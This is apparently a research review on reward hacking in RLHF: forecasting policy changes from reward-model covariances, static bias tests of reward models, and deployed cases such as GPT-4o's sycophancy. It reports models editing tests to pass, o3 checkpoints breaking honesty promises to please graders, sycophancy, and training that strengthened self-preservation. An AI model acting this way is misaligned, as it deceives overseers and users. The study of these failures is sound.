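In their forecasting study, Wang, Zhang and colleagues fixed their predictions before the runs, whereas CHERRL's explanations came afterwards. They started from Qwen chatbots that had already trained for 600 steps on the Qwen reward model from the experiment on inventing and deflecting. These chatbots formatted heavily, with about 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers per answer. The study predicted how the chatbots would change if someone edited the reward model to alter how much score an answer loses when each feature is deleted.

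To change how many points a feature adds to an answer's score, the researchers retrained the reward model on pairs that included answers with and without that feature. They labeled each pair with the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for the original model's score gap. If an answer scores 1 point higher with headers than without them, the label is 0.73, and a new model trained on such labels should reproduce the original score gaps. To make headers add more points, the researchers added 4 to the gap, which changes the label to 0.993. Subtracting 4 from the original gap changes the label to 0.047 and trains the new model to give the answer without headers the higher score.

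The model trained on unshifted labels is the placebo. Retraining can alter a reward model in unintended ways, so comparing the edited models with the original would mix those changes with the effect of the shifted labels. The placebo and the edited models trained on the same 5,997 pairs, and only the labels differed.

The researchers varied the rewards for four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of outside resources. Each reward could be high or low, giving 16 combinations. They used a fractional factorial design to select half of these, setting the reward for resource lists high only when an odd number of the other three rewards was high. Each reward is then high in four of the eight edited models and low in the other four, and each pair of rewards takes all four combinations equally often. This separates the effect of each reward from those of the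 others, but it leaves some joint effects indistinguishable. For example, an interaction between headers and list markers looks the same as one between summaries and resource lists.

Six policies each trained for 50 more steps on the placebo. From each of these six branch points, the researchers then ran nine copies for 200 steps, one on the placebo and eight on the edited models, for a total of 54 runs. Copies from the same branch point saw the same prompts in the same order. Before any of these runs, the researchers had sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from every branch point, scored them with all nine reward models and computed two forecasts:

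- The covariance forecast uses the covariance of each feature with the whole difference between the edited reward and the placebo.
- The price forecast uses only the four price changes. It multiplies each by the covariance between the priced feature and the feature in question, and adds the results.

Both assume that small changes in the reward lead to proportional changes in behaviour. They agree exactly if the edited reward differs from the placebo only by a fixed amount of reward for each unit of the targeted features.

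### Why length separates the two forecasts

Two edits that raised the reward for summaries and lowered it for headers made answers run much longer. By step 200, 48 and 30 percent of answers under these edits hit the length limit, compared with 2 to 3 percent under the placebo. A rule fixed in advance excluded both edits from the main analysis. The other six edits gave 24 pairs of an edit and a feature scored by the reward. In 20 of these pairs, the covariance forecast had the same sign at all six branch points, and in all 20, the feature had moved in the forecast direction by the end of training.

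The price forecast also got its 20 stable directions right, so the difference lies in the sizes of the changes to headers, list markers and length. The researchers measured accuracy as

explained share = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared changes)

A forecast of no change scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1. The covariance forecast scored 0.82 and the price forecast 0.50. Both forecasts used one constant per feature, fitted to the results, so these scores show how well each forecast captured the relative sizes of the changes. Including the two runaway edits would have barely changed the covariance forecast's score, to 0.83, but cut the price forecast's to 0.15.

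| Feature | Explained by covariance | Explained by prices |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |

Prices do well on formatting and even beat covariance on headers. They fail on length because length has no price of its own. Nobody can delete length from an answer and keep every other word. A reward model that has learned to value headers more may also score the longer answers that contain them higher, by more than its price for headers accounts for. This extra payment is part of the difference between the two rewards but not of the list of prices. The next table shows the average change in length for each edit, in standard deviations:

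| Headers | Lists | Summaries | Resource lists | Observed | Covariance forecast | Price forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lower | lower | lower | same | +1.28 | +0.62 | −0.47 |
| lower | higher | lower | higher | +1.54 | +1.17 | −0.19 |
| higher | lower | lower | higher | +1.18 | +1.54 | +0.22 |
| higher | lower | higher | same | +0.54 | +0.72 | +0.20 |
| higher | higher | lower | same | +2.01 | +1.67 | +0.46 |
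| higher | higher | higher | higher | +0.81 | +1.03 | +0.40 |

Answers became much longer after the first edit, even though it lowered the rewards for headers, lists and summaries. A developer looking at those rewards would have expected shorter answers. The covariance forecast correctly predicted that answers would get longer, but it predicted only half the increase.

The planted flaws are artificial, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues also forecast what would happen if a developer replaced the reward model with a better one. They tried Qwen reward models trained on 20,000 and 80,000 comparisons and a Llama model trained on 20,000, reusing the constants from the planted flaws without refitting. The covariance forecast correctly predicted the direction of change in all seven cases where that direction was stable, and it explained 66 percent of the change. This was a stricter test than the one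 that gave 82 percent, because no part of the forecast came from the runs it was predicting. The worst error was with the Llama model, where the policies added about 3.5 times as many headers as forecast.

The method also worked when GRPO replaced the original algorithm, RLOO. On three of the branch points, the forecast got all 22 stable directions right and explained 75 percent of the change, while prices explained 55 percent.

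### How far the policy moves

In theory, the constant multiplying the covariance should eventually level off at 1/β, which is 200 in these experiments, but the fitted constants were only 41 to 49. In separate runs, the researchers increased the reward for headers and lists and varied the KL penalty. Reducing β from 0.01 to 0.0025 should have quadrupled the eventual increase in formatting, but it only raised it from 3.9 to 7.4 elements per answer. Formatting initially increased at nearly the same rate regardless of β, as the theory predicts.

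One possible explanation is that something in the training procedure, perhaps a limit on the size of each update, restrains optimization as an extra KL penalty of about 0.0065 would. Adding a penalty of that size fitted the three curves well. In a later test, the effect appeared again after a price rise, at less than half the size, but did not appear after an equal price cut. For now, a developer can forecast the direction of a change from samples and scores alone, but needs the record of an earlier run to forecast its size.

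### The forecast that turned round

A developer can know that an edit will add headers without knowing whether the edit is worthwhile. So Wang, Zhang and colleagues used the same formula to forecast rent, the gap between the proxy score and the gold score, by treating rent as another feature and computing its covariance with the change in reward.

Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six edits almost perfectly by their effect on rent, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 (1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones). By steps 160 to 200, the correlation had fallen to −0.77. The edit with the best forecast, in the second row of the length table, had the lowest rent of the six early on, at 0.029 standard deviations below the placebo's, but the highest by the end, at 0.232 above. Nearly all the late increase in rent came from falling gold scores.

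A short trial run of 30 steps on each edit would have led a developer to the same mistake as the forecast, because the observed ranking at step 25 was nearly the reverse of the ranking at step 200.

The researchers ruled out two explanations. Some edited rewards had up to 1.56 times the placebo's spread of scores within a prompt, and a larger spread speeds up learning under RLOO. In a second batch with equal spreads, the correlation still fell from 1.00 early to −0.60 late. Under GRPO, which divides out the spread, it fell from 0.89 to −0.83.

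Late rent did track how far the policies had moved, measured as the KL divergence they accumulated beyond that under the placebo. The two edits in the main analysis that lowered the reward for headers moved the policy furthest, and headers fell by two to three times the forecast amount. Wang, Zhang and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so they ran a new test that raised the reward in one edit and lowered it by the same amount in another. The policies again moved further when the reward was lowered, but gold scores did not fall in step with the distance, so distance may accompany the damage without causing it.

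Part of the problem is that the incentive changes during training. When the researchers recomputed the covariances at step 400, after the reward for formatting was reduced, the pressure to remove formatting had doubled under a strong KL penalty (β = 0.02). Under a weaker penalty (β = 0.005), it had reversed, so the edited reward favoured formatting relative to the placebo. The researchers don't know why. They advise repeating the forecast at a checkpoint and tracking the KL divergence.

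The three real replacements of the reward model did not show this reversal. Rent fell under all of them, most under the Qwen model with 80,000 comparisons and least under the Llama model. This was the forecast order, and it still held at step 200. The correct signs are stronger evidence than the order, because three items fall into the right order by chance one time in six. Extending the test to all six branch points gave 18 correct signs out of 18, both early and late. None of the replacements lowered the reward for headers, which may be why they behaved better than the planted edits.

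The same calculation ranked 13 earlier fixes to the reward, including length penalties, by their effect on rent, with a correlation of 0.97 at step 100, though the researchers already knew those outcomes. The correlation for the gold score was only 0.40, so a fix that reduces rent doesn't necessarily improve the answers.

These results come from one policy with 1.7 billion parameters, mostly one family of reward models, and runs of 200 to 400 steps. The planted features were also easy to find and delete with a simple rule. Most of the forecasts concern a change of reward partway through training. They predict how two rewards' signatures will differ from a given starting point, which is easier than predicting the whole signature of a reward used from the beginning. But forecasting took much less compute than training the policy. The 54 runs used 770 GPU-hours, while the sampling, scoring and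 reward-model training for all the experiments took less than 100 in total.

### Traits that nobody rewarded

Broader traits are harder to forecast than headers and length, which are common in the samples and easy to count. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) strengthened 24 traits one at a time, including cooperation, sycophancy, risk-taking and power-seeking, and measured how the others changed. They used four methods: an instruction in the system prompt, a few examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 written examples, and GRPO with an LLM judge's score for the trait as the reward. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, but did not use every method on every model.

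Untargeted traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the targeted one. The same reward affected different models in similar, though not identical, ways. For GRPO, a reward's effects on the other models were the best predictor of its effects on a given model, with a Spearman correlation of 0.63. The effects also depended on the training method. Effects from GRPO and from fine-tuning on examples had a correlation of only 0.42, even when both methods targeted the same trait in the same model.

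Forecasts made without training were less successful. Claude Opus 5.5 read descriptions of the traits and the test questions, then predicted the effects of fine-tuning on examples. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.35 with the actual effects, while the models' predictions of their own changes reached 0.24. Some effects were counterintuitive. Fine-tuning on cooperative answers made all three models more likely to help with harmful requests, and fine-tuning them to claim sentience strengthened self-preservation. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the side effects are structured but hard to predict.

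This contradicts the price experiment less than it may seem, because nobody tried the covariance forecast here. One result fits the covariance law. Under that law, rewarding the score for trait A should change trait B in proportion to Cov(A, B), and rewarding B should change A in proportion to the same covariance, so side effects should be roughly symmetric. The effect of training A on B correlated with the effect of training B on A at 0.56 under GRPO and at 0.18 under fine-tuning on examples, which does not select among the model's own answers. Perfect symmetry was unlikely because each trait had its own training and test questions.

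Much of the change from fine-tuning also had little to do with the target. A run's effect on a trait had a correlation of 0.58 with the average effect of all the other fine-tuning runs on that trait. Qwen3.5-9B tended to drift back towards its base version, refusing fewer harmful requests and showing less care for the user. Without a comparison such as the placebo, a developer could mistake this general drift for an effect specific to one reward. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so part of the unpredictability may be chance.

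### When the policy aims at the grader

The covariance forecast may fail for a policy that has learned to work out what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by planting beliefs in the policy instead of flaws in the reward. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

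The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and manuals. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. If the first copy then writes comprehensions in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap in the grader's favour is 50 percentage points. The documents need to give graders and users opposite preferences because a model told only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing.

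They applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, company leadership and a fictional EU law. Gaps between pairs of those other authorities changed much less. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also describes a test of honesty, in which the model must promise not to use a tool that it needs to finish the task. This table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise:

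| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Training that rewards cheating appears to strengthen a model's tendency to favour the grader. The safety organization Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that passed coding tasks by editing the tests. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The same kind of training raised Kimi K2.5's gap only from 2 to 15 points.

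The evidence for growth during ordinary training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks, and the trend was weak or mixed on two of the four main coding tests. The method also partly failed validation. A model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of those four tests, perhaps because its training had not fully overcome the original model's preference.

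If the trend is general, a reward's failure signature could change as the policy learns about grading. In CHERRL, a rare feature had to appear in the policy's answers before training could reinforce it. A reward-seeking policy could produce the feature as soon as it predicted that the judge would reward it, even if no earlier sample contained it. Samples from an early checkpoint would then be a poor basis for forecasting a later one. Højmark and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, that a sudden rise in the gap during training might warn developers that the grader has begun to reward something they don't want.

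## Testing a reward without training on it

The forecasts by Wang, Zhang and colleagues required far fewer resources than training, but they still needed the record of an earlier run and thousands of answers sampled from the policy. Less demanding tests need only the reward and some outputs that differ in known ways. With matched pairs, a tester compares the scores of two outputs that differ in a single attribute, as Hong and colleagues did with clean and flawed images. In a corruption test, the tester damages a good output in steps and checks that the score falls at each step. Both methods find only the flaws that someone thought to look for. An automated search looks more broadly by having a language model compare outputs with high and low scores, suggest what might explain the difference, and edit the outputs to check each suggestion.

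### Five reward models and five flaws

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for five flaws. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose models share a training procedure but have different base models. The Allen Institute for AI built the fourth on Llama 3.1 8B, which is also the base of one of the Skywork models. The fifth is an older reward model that OpenAssistant built on the language model DeBERTa.

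The length test used school maths problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184 words, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477 words. A reward model should rank the padded and unpadded solutions above the wrong one equally often. The hedging test added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer and measured how much less often the reward model preferred it to a wrong answer stated directly. The answer-order test moved the correct option from A through D. The sycophancy test added a user's wrong suggestion to questions whose answers the reward model otherwise ranked correctly.

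In the table, the effects of padding and hedging are percentage-point changes in accuracy. The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across the four answer positions, averaged over four question sets.

| Reward model | Effect of padding | Effect of hedging | Spread across positions | Sides with a user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | −7.5 | −27.1 | 5 | 31% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | −13.9 | −23.1 | 5 | 24% |
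| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 | −30.6 | 10 | 43% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −25.0 | −22.6 | 8 | 58% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | +34.2 | −9.4 | 22 | 63% |

The DeBERTa model ranked ordinary correct solutions above wrong ones 49.5 percent of the time, which is no better than chance, but 83.7 percent of the time when the correct solutions were padded. Anyone who tested it only on padded solutions would have mistaken a bias toward length for mathematical ability. The four newer models have the opposite bias, which Fein and colleagues link to training data that developers curated to remove the old preference for long answers.

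However, the padding results are a poor guide to how training would change answer length. When the reward models scored 64 answers to each of 512 open-ended prompts, all three Skywork models scored longer answers slightly higher, with average correlations between length and score of 0.07 to 0.13 within a prompt. The longer answers may contain more information, whereas padding the maths solutions mostly just added words. By the covariance law, the correlation within each prompt drives early training. Training the policy that wrote the answers on these rewards would therefore make it slightly wordier at first, even though the rewards penalize padding.

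The fifth flaw is a preference for the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable a text is under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. For text typical of Llama-2-7B, the correlations ranged from −0.21 to +0.16. Most of these effects are weak, and some may reflect quality, which the researchers did not hold fixed.

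The five reward models have mostly similar profiles. All five penalize hedging, often side with users who are wrong, and favour the style of the same Qwen model. The four newer models also penalize padding and do better when the correct option comes first than when it comes last, while the DeBERTa model does the opposite in both cases. The newer models differ mainly in how large these effects are.

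These differences seem to come more from training than from the base model. The Skywork model built on Llama and the Allen Institute's model share a base, but they differ by 17.5 points on padding and about 27 on sycophancy. The Skywork models built on Llama and Qwen 8B share a training procedure, and they differ by only about 6 points on padding and 7 on sycophancy. This is a single comparison, and the pattern does not hold for hedging, where both pairs differ by about 4 points.

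### Which flaws a linear correction removes

A reward model's last step multiplies its internal state h, a long list of numbers, by a fixed list of weights w. To find the direction that represents hedging, Fein and colleagues averaged h over hedged answers, subtracted its average over direct answers, and scaled the result to a length of 1. With p for this direction, the corrected state is

h − (p · h) p

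Suppose an answer's state has a component of 2 along p, and the weights deduct half a point per unit. That component lowers the answer's score by 1 point, and the correction adds that point back.

This almost eliminated the hedging penalty, leaving it within 4 percentage points of zero in every reward model. The padding penalty shrank from 25.0 to 6.4 points in the Allen Institute's model but only from 7.5 to 5.5 in the Skywork model built on Llama. The correction for answer order cut the spread from 22 to 6 points in the DeBERTa model but barely changed it in the two larger Skywork models.

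The correction did not reliably fix sycophancy. On one question set, it reduced how often the larger Qwen-based Skywork model agreed with a wrong user from 36.5 to 16.0 percent. But when the user was right and the reward model wrong, agreement also fell, from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. On another set, the Allen Institute's model became worse on both counts. Agreeing with a user is sometimes correct, and no single direction separated correct agreement from incorrect agreement. Fein and colleagues think that model-specific style is also too entangled with content for this kind of fix.

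Removing a flaw from a reward may not change which outputs it selects. When the reward models picked the best of 64 maths solutions, the length correction raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. Nearly all the gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved from 32.8 to 36.4 percent. The other four changed by at most 0.2 points, and their scores in that sample had already hardly depended on length.

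### Eight reward models on one set of hacks

Larger differences appear in RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 matched pairs that Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *HARVE*. Each pair contains a good answer and a "hacked" one. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers. A language model then rewrote each good answer to add one flaw while keeping its structure and length, and law students reviewed the pairs. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark of general instructions.

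The pairs cover 13 kinds of flaw in five categories: fake or unsupported authority, broken reasoning, sycophancy (which includes removing appropriate caveats), answers to a different question, and polished writing that hides errors. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each reward model scored the good answer higher.

| Reward model | Fake authority | Broken reasoning | Sycophancy | Off-topic | Polished errors |
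|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | 57 | 74 | 83 | 52 | 76 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 90 | 66 | 63 | 52 | 79 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 3B | 55 | 84 | 65 | 89 | 80 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 3B | 78 | 89 | 82 | 81 | 84 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 84 | 79 | 79 | 47 | 72 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 8B | 72 | 84 | 86 | 92 | 84 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 8B | 81 | 79 | 74 | 54 | 76 |
| InternLM2 20B | 84 | 81 | 83 | 67 | 88 |

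GRM and RM-Mistral have similar overall scores, 74 and 71 percent, but nearly opposite weaknesses. GRM often fails on fake authority and seldom on off-topic answers, while RM-Mistral shows the opposite pattern. The gaps are about 30 and 40 points, far more than chance would produce with around 200 pairs in each category. RM-Mistral and FsfairX have almost the same profile despite their different base models. Papers with the same lead author describe both, so shared data or methods may explain the resemblance. This explanation would fit the comparison between the Skywork and Allen Institute models.

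Liu and colleagues also removed several directions at once from the reward models' weights, which raised GRM's score on the benchmark's sycophancy pairs from 65 to 90 percent. This seems to contradict the finding that sycophancy resists linear correction, but those pairs always treat agreement as the flaw, so they can't test whether the edited model also stopped rewarding agreement with users who are right.

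Two reward models can even have profiles with opposite signs. In a small demonstration in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a Skywork reward model scored confident and heavily formatted answers lower, while another reward model, ArmoRM, scored them higher. Each figure comes from two pairs, so the demonstration illustrates opposite profiles but is very weak evidence that these two models have them.

### Preferences described in words

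*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to name the behaviours behind a reward model's scores. Given two answers, this explainer suggests a behaviour that is stronger in the higher-scoring one, such as breaking a process into ordered steps. Another language model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The suggestion passes only if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers it.

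Most descriptions that sound plausible fail this check. Those written by GPT-4o passed in 35 to 38 percent of cases, depending on the reward model. After He and colleagues trained explainers to prefer descriptions that had passed, 38 to 48 percent passed. A language model's untested explanation of why a reward scored one answer higher will therefore probably be wrong.

From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral, the method produced six candidate ways to gain points without giving a better answer:

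- padding the answer
- using more polished wording
- repeating details that the user supplied
- mentioning related topics that nobody asked about
- sounding more decisive
- adding numerical uncertainty ranges

Some of these preferences conflict. An answer can't easily become both more decisive and more uncertain, and He and colleagues also found that RM-Mistral favours direct answers without extra commentary, which is the opposite of padding. Each preference may be real in some contexts, but a verbal description doesn't include the size of the effect or how often the policy produces the behaviour, and the covariance depends on both.

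He and colleagues used the descriptions to retrain the reward models on pairs in which the worse answer showed one of the suspect behaviours. RM-Mistral's score on RewardHackBench rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent, but the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2. Across three reward models, the targeted data added only 0.4 to 3.1 points beyond ordinary data. They did not train a policy, so their experiments can't show whether any of the six behaviours would spread.

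A search can also look for patterns in the preference data instead of testing the reward model. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model write candidate patterns as short programs, so that they could be counted across a dataset. By editing the text, they confirmed that the classifier BERT relied on nine of ten such patterns, while RoBERTa, trained on the same data, relied on only six. Patterns in preference data are therefore flaws that a reward model could have learned, and only testing the model can show which ones it did.

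### Corruption that raises the score

Some metrics give better scores to worse output. Lin (2026), in *ChartGenEval*, tested metrics for rhythm-game charts, the sequences of notes that players hit in time with a song. Many charts can suit the same song, just as many answers can suit the same question, so agreement with one reference chart is a poor measure of quality. Lin damaged human-designed charts by increasing amounts, for example by shuffling note types or inserting sudden bursts of notes. Before the main test, Lin specified which metric should react to each kind of damage and which harmless changes should not affect it. Seven metrics passed on 80 groups of songs.

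In tests on another 40 songs, two familiar metrics improved when charts became more monotonous. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a sequence, and developers usually treat lower values as better. Rewriting charts to use the most common patterns lowered average perplexity by 37 percent, from 9.44 to 5.98. Self-similarity, which measures how much a chart resembles itself over time, rose by 62 percent when Lin replaced varied notes with a repeating four-note loop. Training a generator to improve either metric would therefore reward monotony, a problem psychometricians call construct-irrelevant easiness.

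The same tests exposed construct underrepresentation. Shifting all the notes together by up to 60 milliseconds relative to the music barely changed any of the main metrics computed from the chart alone, because the intervals between notes stayed the same. A generator can also raise one of the metrics that passed, the share of notes that fall on the beat, by deleting the notes that don't, so Lin reads this metric together with the number of notes.

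Corruption tests suit rewards for outputs that are easy to damage in a known way. If a score improves when outputs are damaged in a particular way, that is strong evidence against using it alone. The tests don't show whether a generator trained on the score would learn to cause that damage, and Lin trained no generator against these metrics.

### From test accuracy to trained policies

Researchers have mostly studied whether static tests predict training by using a single number, ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same data after randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. Every model took a turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies. The researchers then optimized a policy against each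 and computed

share of gain kept = (gold gain from optimizing the proxy) / (gold gain from optimizing the gold reward)

Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reported values of Kendall's tau, another rank measure, imply that the more accurate of two proxies gave the better result about 83 percent of the time under best-of-n and 73 percent under PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to very different policies.

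The choice of test pairs can matter more than the choice of reward model. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 ways to build a test from maths problems. For each of 14 reward models, they drew the proxy and gold curves under best-of-n and measured

degree of overoptimization = (area between the two curves) / (area under the gold curve)

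They then calculated r², the share of the variation in this quantity that each test's scores explained. With one of their two policies, a test that compared human-written solutions with wrong ones from GPT-4 had an r² of 0.03. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the GPT-4 ones were much longer, so a reward model could tell them apart by length. r² rose to 0.82 when a language model rewrote the human solutions step by step and the wrong ones came from a variety of models. The best test, with three correct and three wrong solutions per problem, reached 0.94.

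That last figure is probably optimistic, because it is the highest of 16 and rests on 14 reward models and one subject. Kim and colleagues also found that the tests that correlated most strongly with the degree of overoptimization were not the best predictors of PPO results. One test had an r² of nearly 0.9 for overoptimization but 0.74 for PPO results, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO results. They see this as Goodhart's law applied to benchmark design.

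When choosing test pairs on a fixed budget, Wen and colleagues got better predictions from more answers per prompt than from more prompts. Pairing very good answers with middling ones worked best for PPO, while pairing middling answers with poor ones worked better for best-of-n. PPO pushes the policy further, so errors near the top of the range of answer quality matter more.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy can mislead because training applies the reward only to the policy's own outputs. The paper therefore measures accuracy on the prompts used in training. But when Wen and colleagues replaced the benchmark's answers with ones from the starting policy, the correlation rose only from 0.61 to 0.65 under PPO and fell from 0.75 to 0.64 under best-of-n. The starting policy's answers may still differ too much from the optimized policy's.

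*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder benchmark in which the reward model must usually pick the one correct answer out of four. Most prompts come from real users and were previously unpublished. Some questions have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model loses marks if its scores differ more among right answers than between right and wrong ones. Benchmark results correlate strongly with performance under best-of-n. They are also a useful signal for PPO, but PPO performance can drop significantly if the reward model and the policy come from different base models. The highest-scoring reward model may therefore be the wrong choice for a particular policy.

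Most of these studies use another model or an answer key as the standard of quality. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes instead. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the choices of nine reward models and put the resulting chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports 12,190 votes. Human votes are a better standard of overall quality, but the study gives each reward a single rating, which can't show whether accuracy, honesty or style suffered.

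### Predicting which quality suffers

Wen and colleagues' results by subject come closest to testing whether a reward's profile carries over to the policy. They measured accuracy and the outcome of optimization separately for chat, difficult chat, code, maths and safety. If profiles carry over, accuracy in each subject should be the best predictor of results in that subject. This held for three of the five subjects under best-of-n, and for two, code and safety, under PPO. The correlation between maths accuracy and maths results fell from 0.61 under best-of-n to 0.15 under PPO, perhaps because training on one type of prompt affects behaviour on the others. However, these reward models differed only in how many labels were randomly wrong, so they may have had no distinctive weaknesses to carry over.

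Nadaf proposes a sharper experiment but has not yet run it. Researchers would leave one quality out when evaluating a reward model during its development, check whether a static test identifies the gap, and then train a policy to see whether that quality declines.

Testing without training had mixed results for the two chatbot rewards that Wang, Du and colleagues compared. Scores on the starting policies' answers correctly suggested that the Qwen reward would increase fabrication, but they suggested the wrong direction of change in the most dramatic case, the Llama policy trained on the Llama reward.

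### What a clean result leaves open

Static tests produce false alarms because a flaw in the reward harms the policy only if the policy learns to exploit it during training. Two of the flaws planted in Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiment never led to hacking, and Huang, Zeng and colleagues' policies never exploited their reward's tendency to score nonsense answers highly. A matched-pair test would easily have detected all three flaws. A developer who rejected every reward with a detectable flaw would also have rejected all five reward models in Fein and colleagues' study, since each failed several tests.

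Missed flaws are the more serious problem. Six of the eight reward models on RewardHackBench ranked every pair correctly for one kind of broken reasoning, but with about 70 such pairs, a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to 4 percent. Those pairs also came from a language model that was asked to introduce a particular flaw, whereas a policy in training can produce millions of outputs and is reinforced for whichever ones score well. More pairs would reduce the uncertainty about the listed flaws but would not test for others. A theorem about audit data sets a formal limit on what such tests can guarantee. The results for reward models may not extend to LLM judges, which psychometric studies have examined separately.

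A static test is therefore more useful for identifying problems to look for than for deciding that a reward is fit to use. For example, the Qwen reward's higher scores for invented details could have been measured before training, and would have been a good reason to add more prompts with false premises to the evaluation.

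## What deployed systems have shown

A static test starts from a reward, but developers of released systems usually start from an odd behaviour that users have noticed and then look for the reward that produced it. These cases involve large models and real conversations, but a released model has usually been trained on many rewards at once, and only its developer has the data to identify which one was responsible. OpenAI, Meta and the coding company Cursor have each published such a diagnosis.

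### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names a new reward as a likely contributor. The reward was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

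The update combined this reward with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the primary reward deducts 1 point per unit of flattery and the ratings reward adds 2. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, each unit of flattery lowers the total reward by 0.4 points, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it raises the total by 0.2. A moderate change in the weights can therefore reverse the incentive, even if neither reward changes.

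The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the ratings reward. Retraining it that way would have shown how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings rather than the other changes.

Several layers of testing missed the problem. Offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Thumbs-up ratings are among the measures used in such tests, so this one partly shared the bias of the reward it was supposed to check. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update, which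 it later called the wrong decision.

Two days after the rollout, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, and the next day it began restoring the earlier model. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with personality, reliability or deception could now block a launch, even if the A/B results were good. It also planned a trial phase before release for users who wanted to give feedback. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. OpenAI did not say in either post that it would stop training on thumbs-up ratings.

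### A heart emoji with a control group

Meta ran the kind of controlled comparison that the GPT-4o case lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would add a heart emoji, called a Love reaction, to a response. Users add one to only about 0.1 percent of responses. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same helpfulness and safety rewards, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and varied only the weight on the Love reward.

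Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The table combines the results of this live test with other measurements from *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*.

| Measure | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
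| Helpfulness score | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Response length | baseline | +1% | −2% |

The most visible change was in tone, which became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The version with the highest weight also ended conversations unnecessarily, sometimes saying goodbye repeatedly. The safety score fell by similar amounts in both versions trained on Love reactions. The helpfulness and safety scores come from reward models and have no natural zero, so the direction of the changes is more meaningful than the percentages.

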